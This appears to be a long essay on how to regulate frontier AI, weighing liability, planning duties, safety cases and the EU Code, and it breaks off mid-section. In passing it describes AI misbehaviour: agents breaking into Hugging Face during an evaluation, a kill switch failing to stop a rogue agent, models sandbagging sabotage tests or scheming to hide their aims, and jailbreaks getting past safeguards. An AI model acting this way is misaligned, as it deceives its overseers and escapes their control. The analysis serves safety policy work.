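The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials including Ferguson, held its first official meeting on 15 October. The meeting started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force set up a working group on the accord and commissioned a report on AI risks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules.

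On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. The companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the companies also promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

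The dates address an early complaint that the original accord had no deadlines, but they also make checkbox compliance easy. By the end of January, a company could have hired an auditor, published a process and convened a committee without anyone having learned whether its controls work. The companies have promised to monitor their models in certain "critical areas," but those areas had not been fully defined after the meeting, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The auditors' findings, if the companies publish them, will be more informative than the auditors' appointment.

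### Paying for harm afterwards

Many critics of codified duties would rather punish harm after it happens, through lawsuits or by enforcing existing laws. Ferguson takes this approach. He has warned about moats, but he has also opened an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The task force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply, according to Baker Botts.

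Liability appeals to people worried about paperwork. If a developer must pay for the damage its model does, no regulator has to say how many tests it should run. The developer has its own reason to find the dangers that matter, and it gains nothing from reports that don't reduce the risk. A small firm with a harmless product pays almost nothing.

The standard reply is that liability fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. If a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, and society would gain from spending up to that amount to prevent it. But the developer can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and liability gives it a hundredth of the incentive it should have. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. A startup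 worth $500 million would be even more so, with an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Relying on liability would therefore spare small developers the paperwork, but it would also give them the weakest incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

Courts could narrow the gap by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, but this works only if such cases reach court before a disaster happens. Lawmakers could also require insurance, if an insurer were willing to cover the loss. The insurer would probably want to see the developer's tests and safeguards before setting a price. Even then, victims might struggle to prove that a particular model had helped a particular attacker.

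Liability also doesn't get rid of written standards. In a negligence case, a court considers other companies' practices as evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that commitments like the White House accord can shape expectations of reasonable care over time, even for companies that never signed. A small developer sued in 2030 could be judged against practices that six large companies wrote down in 2026. A court may decide that those practices were too lax or didn't suit a smaller firm, but the developer would learn this only after the harm.

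## The case for procedural duties while risk science is immature

Under liability, a court works out after the harm what a careful developer would have done. Defenders of procedural duties want the developer to work it out beforehand and in writing, so that an official can read the result and object. They don't deny that this produces paperwork, but they think nobody yet knows enough about the risks to write a better kind of rule. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

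1. Nobody can state a safe level of risk for a frontier model in terms that anyone could measure.
2. A regulator therefore can't set an outcome standard, meaning a rule that fixes the result and lets the developer choose how to reach it.
3. Nor should a regulator prescribe technical methods in detail, because such rules would soon be obsolete.
4. Serious harm could come before the science improves, so having no rules is also dangerous.
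5. The law should therefore require developers to analyze the risks of their models, write the analysis down, act on it and revise it as they learn more.

AI risk is hard to measure partly because rare events take so long to observe. Suppose a government would accept one chance in 10,000 per year that a given model contributes to a catastrophe. Confirming from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that models met this standard would take about 30,000 years of model use without a catastrophe. Nobody can wait that long, so older industries calculate the risk instead. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that US nuclear regulators quantify the risk from a power plant only for dangers that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. For weapons made with AI help, he had no past incidents from which to estimate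 a frequency, and the models that worried people most did not exist yet.

Technical rules have a different weakness in that they can become outdated. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers had relied heavily on human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behavior might work better. A law that prescribed human feedback would have tied developers to the older method and given them little reason to look for another. A fixed rule can also fail from the start to prevent the harm it was written to address. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race in an AI system, which wouldn't stop the system from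 discriminating by zip code.

Some people respond to ignorance about the risks with proposals other than procedural duties. Some want developers to stop until they can give high assurance of safety, and others want governments to hold off on regulation. Karnofsky rejects both because mature risk management could take decades. That is a good reason not to postpone all regulation. It is a weaker reason to reject a halt, because it shows mainly that the halt would be long, and someone who thought the danger great enough could accept that. Karnofsky also thinks a halt is unrealistic, but that is a forecast about companies and governments. So his argument works best for people who expect frontier development to continue whether or not they want it to.

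### Releasing a safety policy like a product

Karnofsky wants companies to develop risk management the way they develop software, by releasing a rough version early, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He describes if-then commitments as "a sort of minimum viable product," the industry's term for the simplest version worth releasing. The companies also presented their early frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, OpenAI labeled its own "Beta," and Anthropic wrote that its commitments were a current best guess. Karnofsky thought companies would otherwise likely do almost nothing until the risks became clearer, and that trying imperfect practices might be the fastest way to collect the data that rigorous research would need.

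Karnofsky also wanted critics to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually answers its open questions, rather than whether the framework is rigorous enough. He conceded that in December 2024 companies had published few revisions and many had no framework at all. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had, through her, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

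The approach has since done fairly well by the number of frameworks and revisions, but that measure counts revisions as progress whether they strengthen or weaken a framework. The Carnegie Endowment primer counted three companies with relatively detailed frameworks in September 2024. Twelve companies now have frameworks, and Anthropic is on its ninth version. Anthropic's version 3.0 added Risk Reports but also dropped the promise to pause.

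The comparison with software is weakest on feedback. Users complain within hours when an app crashes, but a company that sets a capability threshold too high may not find out until somebody misuses the model. Companies have therefore learned fastest about running a policy, such as how long an assessment takes and which requirements staff find unworkable. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments for this kind of practical reason. It has learned more slowly about the risk itself, as its inconclusive biology trial showed.

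Frequent revision can also allow what a company finds alarming to change gradually. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause now. This argument relies partly on hindsight, since anyone who invents 2020's conditions today knows which ones came true. Still, a company that rewrites its thresholds every few months never has to explain why something it would once have found alarming no longer matters. If it kept its old thresholds public and gave a reason for each change, outsiders could at least see how far its standards had shifted.

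### Management-based regulation

Legal scholars studied procedural duties long before frontier safety frameworks existed. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of rule by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules prescribe results. Management-based rules require the firm to plan, which means identifying its hazards, choosing measures against them, checking whether the measures work and correcting them if they don't.

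Food safety is their most detailed example. US meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The processor charts each stage of production, lists what could go wrong there, and picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point it sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when something exceeds the limit, including how it will keep the affected food off the market. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the processor chooses the limits.

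A frontier safety framework resembles a HACCP plan with capability thresholds in place of critical limits, but food processors know more about their hazards than AI developers do. A processor that sets a cooking temperature can rely on long-established research into what kills salmonella. Regulators already knew what makes people ill, but they left the details to processors because plants vary so much and because laboratory results may arrive after perishable meat has shipped.

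Chemical plants are a closer match. Serious accidents are rare, and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. A 1992 rule requires firms to analyze what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. But chemical engineers understand their materials much better than AI developers understand their models.

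Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules make the most sense when the government can't easily measure the harm and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for a single technical rule to suit them. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. The leading developers build fairly similar models, so it meets the second mostly because the technology changes so fast. There are also very few leading developers, which makes close supervision more practical than it is in the food industry. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration lacks the resources to do so and checks them afterwards. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read than either, though each would be much harder to judge.

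### What a duty to plan can make a firm do

A law can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when each is enough. A firm first decides whether to spend an amount C on planning. If it doesn't plan, it expects a penalty P₁. After planning, it learns M, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and it expects a penalty P₂ if it plans but doesn't follow through. Writing E(M) for the value of M that the firm expects at the outset, the firm will roughly:

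- plan if E(M) − C is greater than −P₁;
- carry out the plan if M is greater than −P₂.

If a firm finds that it would gain from carrying out its plan, the government only has to require the planning. If the firm would lose, it won't carry out the plan unless the government enforces that too. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that most cases require enforcement at both stages, because firms would neither plan enough nor follow through on their own.

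Suppose a trial of whether a model helps novices make weapons costs $5 million, and the developer expects to gain $1 million from acting on what it learns. It will run the trial only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $4 million. Now suppose the results show that the developer should delay the release, which would cost it $200 million. A duty to test and report would give it no reason to delay, apart from any embarrassment the report causes. The expected penalty for ignoring the results would have to exceed $200 million, so if a regulator caught one case in ten, the fine would have to be more than $2 billion.

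If the penalties for not carrying out a plan are heavy, a firm that expects its plan to be expensive has a reason to avoid planning, or to hide what the planning revealed. Coglianese and Lazer warned in 2003 that firms might treat planning as a "paper exercise" for this reason. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic under its old policy fits that warning. A regulator therefore needs people who can check the analysis against the underlying data, because a firm may have designed a tidy plan to cost it nothing.

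### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best evidence that planning duties can work comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based laws to control toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to these laws and some not. The plants that had to plan made larger cuts, in pounds, to their total releases of toxic chemicals and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

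This is much stronger evidence than a few success stories, because the comparison covers so many plants and accounts for changes that affected all of them. But it isn't a randomized experiment, and states that adopted the laws may have been putting other pressure on their factories at the same time. The release figures are also the plants' own reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that regulators' ability to monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. That caution applies even more to an AI developer's own test results, which outsiders often cannot check.

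Massachusetts went furthest in relying on planning alone. Its law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their plants, look for ways to use less and have a state-authorized planner certify their plans, but it doesn't require them to carry out the plans. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. A facility could have qualified with one cheap project, but the figure suggests that many firms found savings they hadn't looked for before.

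AI developers will find some measures of that kind, such as a filter that blocks weapons questions, which may cost little and spare the company a scandal. But holding back a finished model is very different from using less solvent, and a law that only requires planning can't be expected to make a company do it.

Evidence from food safety also supports planning duties, but with a similar limitation. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett as showing that foodborne illness fell after the adoption of HACCP. In meat and poultry, however, the Department of Agriculture combined the planning duty with limits on E. coli and salmonella, which it enforced through sampling. Fewer people may have become ill because firms planned better, because they feared failing the tests, or for both reasons.

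A planning law also has to keep working after its first year. The first review of a factory is likely to find the easiest savings, and a busy manager can copy the second plan from the first. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to require continual updates and, in some cases, to audit the plans. They write that even these measures never guarantee good results.

The EU already imposes a similar duty on online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent audit. The Act is a closer precedent for the Code than meatpacking because the harms it covers include effects on elections and children's mental health, which are hard to measure and have many causes. The best way to judge such a regime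 is to follow one risk through successive reports. If a platform finds that its recommendations show self-harm material to teenagers, its next report should describe what it changed and how much exposure fell. A platform that listed the same measures every year without figures could still satisfy an auditor who checked only for completeness.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level, from rules, such as a duty to test models under a named protocol. They recommend that a legal regime start mostly with principles, with close supervision of developers, and add more rules as good practices emerge and regulators become more expert.

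Some writers expect specific rules to encourage box-ticking, since a developer can do only what the rule names. Coglianese and Lazer worry more about vague rules, which leave an inspector unable to tell whether a firm's procedures are good enough and make it easier for a friendly inspector to give the firm the benefit of the doubt. Both problems are real, and rewording a rule mostly trades one for the other. Much depends on whether someone with enough knowledge and authority reads what the developer submits.

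Schuett and colleagues accept this, and most of their proposal concerns supervision. Regulators would need the power to demand information and to correct practices that violate the principles. Regulators might also require a safety case before a developer deploys a new system, or station staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent outsiders would test the models and check whether developers had followed their own policies. Governments would urgently hire people who could judge this material. If a legislature adopted the broad principles without the supervision, it would get the vague law that critics fear.

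Some requirements can be specific from the start. Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices and thought regulators could already be fairly specific about how outsiders report ordinary software flaws, how developers label AI-generated material and what information they disclose about their models. Security fell in the middle, because national security experts know a great deal about determined attackers but less about attacks peculiar to AI. The researchers recommended abstract duties for misuse monitoring, training data and safety research, where methods were changing or experts disagreed.

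Their recommendation depends on assumptions that they list. The most important is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for it. That seems right, since finding a flaw in an argument is easier than constructing a good one, but a regulator might still be bad at both. To judge a developer's claim about biological weapons, it would need biologists, access to the model and enough time to run its own tests.

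Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, and they admit that this could favor either approach. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also be good at gaming a rule. US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order. It began with concrete rules that the government's own experts wrote, and it moved toward principles later. Governments have no comparable advantage in expertise in frontier AI, where companies employ many of the leading safety researchers.

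### When immaturity stops being an excuse

The main objection to this argument is that developers can use immature science as an excuse indefinitely. A developer controls access to its models and can pay for better research than almost anyone else, so it has a lot of influence over how quickly the science matures. It also benefits from loose wording, such as the Code's "appropriate," as long as nobody can say exactly what the wording requires. If better measurements would bring stricter rules, developers have a reason to develop them slowly.

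Defenders reply that the law can require developers to revise their analysis and publish what they learned. This works only if the revisions have to contain something new. A developer could list the questions its last report left open, describe the evidence it has gathered since, and explain what it changed as a result. If it still couldn't say after two years whether its biology tests predicted anything about real novices, it would have to explain which study would answer this and who was running it. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish in full, but the regulator could still receive them. Massachusetts treats firms' toxics plans as confidential business information, so the public can't tell which firms learned anything from writing them.

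Governments would also have to revise their own rules, which is harder for them than for companies. Karnofsky notes that every change to a statute means another political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. He suggests laws that require broad features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies, or new public institutes that begin with only advisory powers. These arrangements reduce the risk of writing a bad rule into law, but they make it easier for temporary vagueness to become permanent. A legislature could guard against that by giving the broad duties an expiry date, so that someone would have to defend them again.

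Regulators could begin to set outcome rules once a few measurements became reliable. Different teams testing the same model would need to get similar results, which they don't yet do consistently, as the jump in Meta's cyber score under better elicitation showed. A legal limit on that score would have rewarded Meta for testing badly. Scores would also have to predict something people care about, such as how well novices do in a laboratory with the model's help. Developers could test their safeguards by estimating before release how long a skilled attacker would need to get past them, then comparing the estimate with what happened. The tests would also have to finish while the model was still in use.

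These measurements can improve at different rates. The Department of Agriculture could set limits for particular bacteria while still requiring processors to plan for other hazards. Coglianese and Crum similarly think a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes, even though no single test could cover a general-purpose model. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, might be an early candidate for an outcome rule, because testers can attack a model repeatedly and count how often they succeed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies could set a required level of resistance and let developers decide how to reach it.

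Better tests could measure how much a model raises the chance of an attack, but a legislature would still have to decide how much of an increase the public should accept.

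## The case for requiring an argument that the model is safe

If a legislature decided how much extra risk to accept, someone would still have to show that a given model stayed within that limit. Advocates of safety cases would give that job to the developer, who would have to argue from evidence that the model is safe enough for its stated use. The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer then looks for flaws, and the decision-makers read the result.

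Supporters think this makes box-ticking harder because the developer has to defend a conclusion about a specific model. Under a simple duty to test for weapons risk, the developer complies by running the tests. In a safety case, those tests count only if they help show that the model is safe, and the developer has to explain how. Rerunning a biology test that every new model passes would add nothing to the argument.

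### What a safety case contains

A safety case has four parts, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The objectives define "safe enough." The paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope specifies when the argument holds, including who can use the model and how long the case stays valid.

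Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer. If someone finds a way around a filter a month after release, the developer can also use the argument's structure to trace which claims relied on that filter.

Safety cases spread in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave developers too little reason to examine whether the system as a whole was safe. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator may now have to approve a safety case before it licenses an operator.

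A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues say the case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why each capability threshold is set where it is. OpenAI's report on o3 would have failed this requirement because it never explained its verdict.

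Developers can argue for safety in several ways. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare them to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model might be capable of causing a catastrophe, but safeguards prevent it.
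- **Trustworthiness:** the robber doesn't steal. The model could do serious harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. People rely on the judgment of another AI system that has earned their trust.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. Inability arguments are the most practical, and they can be very strong if a model falls far short of the dangerous ability. But they won't last, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Trustworthiness arguments for advanced models will probably need fundamental research advances.

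### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model through its own website for one year. Its top claim is that the model will not materially help novices build a biological weapon. The developer tests it with proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model which fails them could not do the dangerous thing either. An inability argument built on the pattern in Clymer and colleagues would look roughly like this:

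| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the main ways a novice could use the model | Threat models by biologists, and a red team's list of strategies | An outside expert names a plausible route that is missing |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't help along those routes | Trials that compare task scores with how novices perform in harmless laboratory work | Novices do much better with a model that failed the tasks |
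| The model fails the tasks | Scores well below a limit set in advance, and failures on easier versions too | Scores near the limit |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Extra training on expert demonstrations, good tools and repeated attempts | Another team gets much higher scores from the same model |
| The model will stay incapable for the year | Forecasts, continued testing and secure weights | A new tool or further training raises its scores |

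Each row also needs a threshold for how much help is material. A developer might, for instance, set a limit on how much more often novices with the model can complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine. Without such a threshold, the developer could decide after the trial that whatever help the model gave was immaterial.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth row, because a low score could also mean that the testers failed to bring the ability out.

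Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model could give dangerous help. A harmless model would score low 95 percent of the time. If the testers elicit well, a dangerous model would score low only 5 percent of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is then

(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 2 percent.

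Now suppose the testers use a default prompt and no tools, so that a dangerous model would score low 60 percent of the time. A low score then leaves a 21 percent chance that the model is dangerous. A checklist entry would read "biology tests completed, score below limit" in both cases. In a safety case, the developer has to defend how it elicited the model's abilities, and a reviewer can challenge that defense.

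In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered supervised fine-tuning the best way to elicit an ability. The testers do the task themselves, train the model on their demonstrations, and see whether it can then do the task. If it still can't, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But it might have succeeded with a different method from the one demonstrated, or with more demonstrations. Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that researchers didn't yet understand well when the technique works.

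Anthropic describes a harder situation, in which a model does well enough on sabotage tests that its developer can't rule out sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). The developer may have other reasons to think the model isn't deceptive, but it can no longer make a simple argument from low scores.

The inability argument already fails at the third row for the leading models whose developers could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. Those developers can keep the same top claim, but they have to switch to a control argument. They must show that their safeguards block requests for weapons advice, that nobody can steal the weights, and that their red teams attacked the safeguards about as hard as real users will.

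The last of these is difficult because users can collectively put in far more effort than any test team. Suppose one attempted jailbreak in 10,000 succeeds. A red team making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, while a million attempts by users would produce about 100 successes. The developer could accurately report that the red team found no jailbreak, but this would not support the top claim unless the developer could also catch successful attempts quickly or show that one success was not enough to build a weapon.

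### How far the Code goes

The Code already requires some of this reasoning. Under Measure 7.2(1), a signatory's Model Report must include a detailed justification of why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable. A list of completed tests without an explanation of what the results imply wouldn't meet that requirement. Critics who describe the Code as purely a set of documents to file overlook this provision, which is one of its most demanding.

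A full safety case would still need more than Measure 7.2(1) requires. Under the measure, a signatory does not have to break its conclusion into sub-claims or match each one with evidence. In the weapons example, a signatory could write several persuasive pages about low test scores and never mention that the conclusion depends on good elicitation. An alert official might notice the omission, but a safety case would have shown it as an unsupported claim.

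The signatory also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas regulators that require safety cases usually set the objectives themselves. A signatory can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the justification, while an applicant for a nuclear license must wait for the regulator's approval. The Code does ask signatories to name conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much as a safety case states its scope.

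These differences give the AI Office a lot of discretion. It could read Measure 7.2(1) strictly and send questions back whenever a conclusion didn't follow from the results, or it could accept a page of confident prose without checking the reasoning. Signatories don't have to publish their Model Reports in full, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which it is doing.

Requiring a full safety case for every model has drawbacks. A safety case takes more work to write than a conventional report, and a developer can't be sure in advance that a reviewer will accept it. Buhl and colleagues also note that these documents can be long, technical and partly secret. Reviewers have to use judgment, so they may accept a poor case or unfairly favor a company.

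They still favor safety cases for the riskiest frontier models because the technology changes fast and only a few well-funded developers would have to write them. Regulators could use specific rules where the risks are better understood, and could turn good practices from earlier safety cases into rules for later models of similar ability.

Templates would reduce the work of writing a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In *Safety Cases*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases could help developers meet their Seoul commitments. But templates also make it easier to fill in the boxes without thinking.

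### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's Risk Reports

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. "Ideally," the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new kinds of complexity.

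It matters that a safety case covers training, because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. A safety case that covered only the public release would have come too late to prevent that.

Under the proposal, as 卜淑情 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case should cover how the developer trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors what it does. Another member of the team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

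The guidelines on dissent and vetoes are the most promising because they give someone a reason and the authority to challenge the conclusion. Many of the others describe steps, such as reviewing training data, attacking the containment system and keeping tamper-proof records. A team could complete all of these steps without arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable.

A safeguard that works on paper may also fail in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. A good safety case would include evidence that the automatic pause stopped real runs, because a description of the mechanism does little to show that it works. Robinson also thinks AI companies should learn from safety experts in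 fields such as nuclear engineering, where safety cases are familiar.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines and thinks fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement. But he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Like Collman and colleagues, he worries about relying on a list of known risks.

By November OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released outside the company. Shortly afterwards, the company's leaders proposed that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)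 reported that the proposal left open how to enforce this and what role governments would have.

Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose in a different way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to defend a conclusion about the remaining risk, so it must state premises that a system card can omit.

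But a Risk Report can justify more risk by pointing to greater benefits. A safety case with a numerical objective has a limit that the model can fail to meet. A reader of a Risk Report without such a limit may follow the reasoning and still not know what result would have changed the decision.

Anthropic's concession about its quick biology tests shows the advantage of making a safety argument publicly. The company gave up a premise and had to look for other evidence, whereas a policy that required only the tests would have let it keep running them.

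### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The most basic objection to safety cases is that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, made this confirmation bias central to her criticism of safety cases in 2011. She would rather have engineers do hazard analysis, in which they start by asking how a particular system could cause harm.

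Clymer and colleagues accept Leveson's related point that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. In the weapons example, the team might spend months on elicitation and never consider whether the model could help a novice steal a pathogen from a laboratory instead of making one. A reviewer might spend weeks checking the test scores and overlook the same route. A neatly organized argument may make the gap harder to see, because every claim in it has supporting evidence.

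In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and they missed the hazards that mattered.

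The Nimrod safety case is serious evidence against the view that the format itself prevents checkbox compliance. The people responsible had to argue that a particular aircraft was safe, which is the kind of argument supporters want from AI developers, but they produced the document without learning about the danger it was supposed to control. AI developers have a much shorter record to be complacent about, but a company that had released ten models without a catastrophe might start to treat the eleventh safety case as a formality.

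Haddon-Cave proposed that the military keep making such arguments but call them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that a separate group of outside experts write a risk case against the model. The developer and its critics would exchange arguments, partly in person, and an evaluator would decide after reading both sides. Regulators would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into finding dangers as into defending the model.

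This is a good way to counter confirmation bias if the critics have the time and access to do their own tests. They needn't be impartial, because their job is to find what the developer missed. An evaluator could also reward them for finding a serious danger that neither the developer nor the regulator had considered. OpenAI's dissent is a version that takes fewer resources, but its author works on the same team and may find it awkward to block a colleague's project. The company has also brought in outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases," according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

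Safety cases are popular in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that empirical evidence for them is scarce, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners aren't neutral, however, because they use the method for a living. Supporters have no study like Bennear's comparison of 31,000 factories to show that the requirement itself reduces harm.

The experience of other industries may not carry over to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds that safety cases for frontier AI borrow the name and rationale of established practice but differ considerably from it. Long (2026) describes an important difference in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers usually consider a system's intended use in a specified environment and leave out deliberate attacks, whereas the weapons example is almost entirely about such attacks. Long also argues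 that applying the usual methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

### Whether strong cases will arrive in time

Even people who like safety cases in principle may doubt that companies will produce good ones before they are needed. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a less than 20 percent chance that companies will make such a case before deploying AI that outperforms the best human experts, if that AI arrives soon. A high-assurance case would have to give auditors a convincing argument that the system posed very little risk of an existential catastrophe.

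One obstacle is that a developer would have to protect the model's weights against the most capable governments. Greenblatt thinks no AI company is likely to achieve this within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity. Another obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its aims while pursuing them. Developers would struggle to gather enough evidence to rule it out with known methods, since a scheming model might behave perfectly during tests. Greenblatt also expects that companies without a strong case would be unlikely to pause without outside pressure.

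Buhl and colleagues reply to the technical half of this argument that if nobody can make an adequate safety case for a very dangerous system, nobody should deploy it. Missing science is then a reason to hold the system back, and the requirement is useful because it reveals what is missing. They also want developers to start writing safety cases now, because the method will improve with practice, but they warn decision-makers not to rely on early ones.

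That reply works only if somebody can block a release. A company that writes safety cases voluntarily can lower its standard of proof until the next model meets it, and each reduction may look reasonable at the time. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to declare that models lacked certain capabilities, and the people writing a safety case would face just as much of it. A regulator with the power to block a release could keep the standard from dropping, though it would face pressure too if blocking a release let a foreign competitor go first.

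Weaker cases may still be worth having. A developer could say that it can't show the risk is below one in a thousand, explain which evidence is missing and give its reasons for going ahead. Readers might think the decision reckless, but they would know what the company believed and which premise to dispute. Such a case wouldn't make the model safe, but it would make it hard for the company to present a completed checklist as evidence of safety.

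People who hold the four views disagree mostly about questions that evidence can help answer. They disagree about whether following the Code should count as proof of compliance with the AI Act, whether words like "appropriate" make a developer exercise judgment, what changes when the law binds companies to their own frameworks, and whether frameworks have changed what companies release. They also expect different things from outside evaluators and public scorecards, and would write the rules differently.

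## Whether following the EU Code proves compliance with the AI Act

Following the Code gives a developer good evidence, but not proof, that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. Signing the Code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity," although people often say it does. Such a presumption would require regulators to assume the developer complies until they can show otherwise, so signing would let a developer settle most of its legal position with paperwork.

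### What adherence is worth in law

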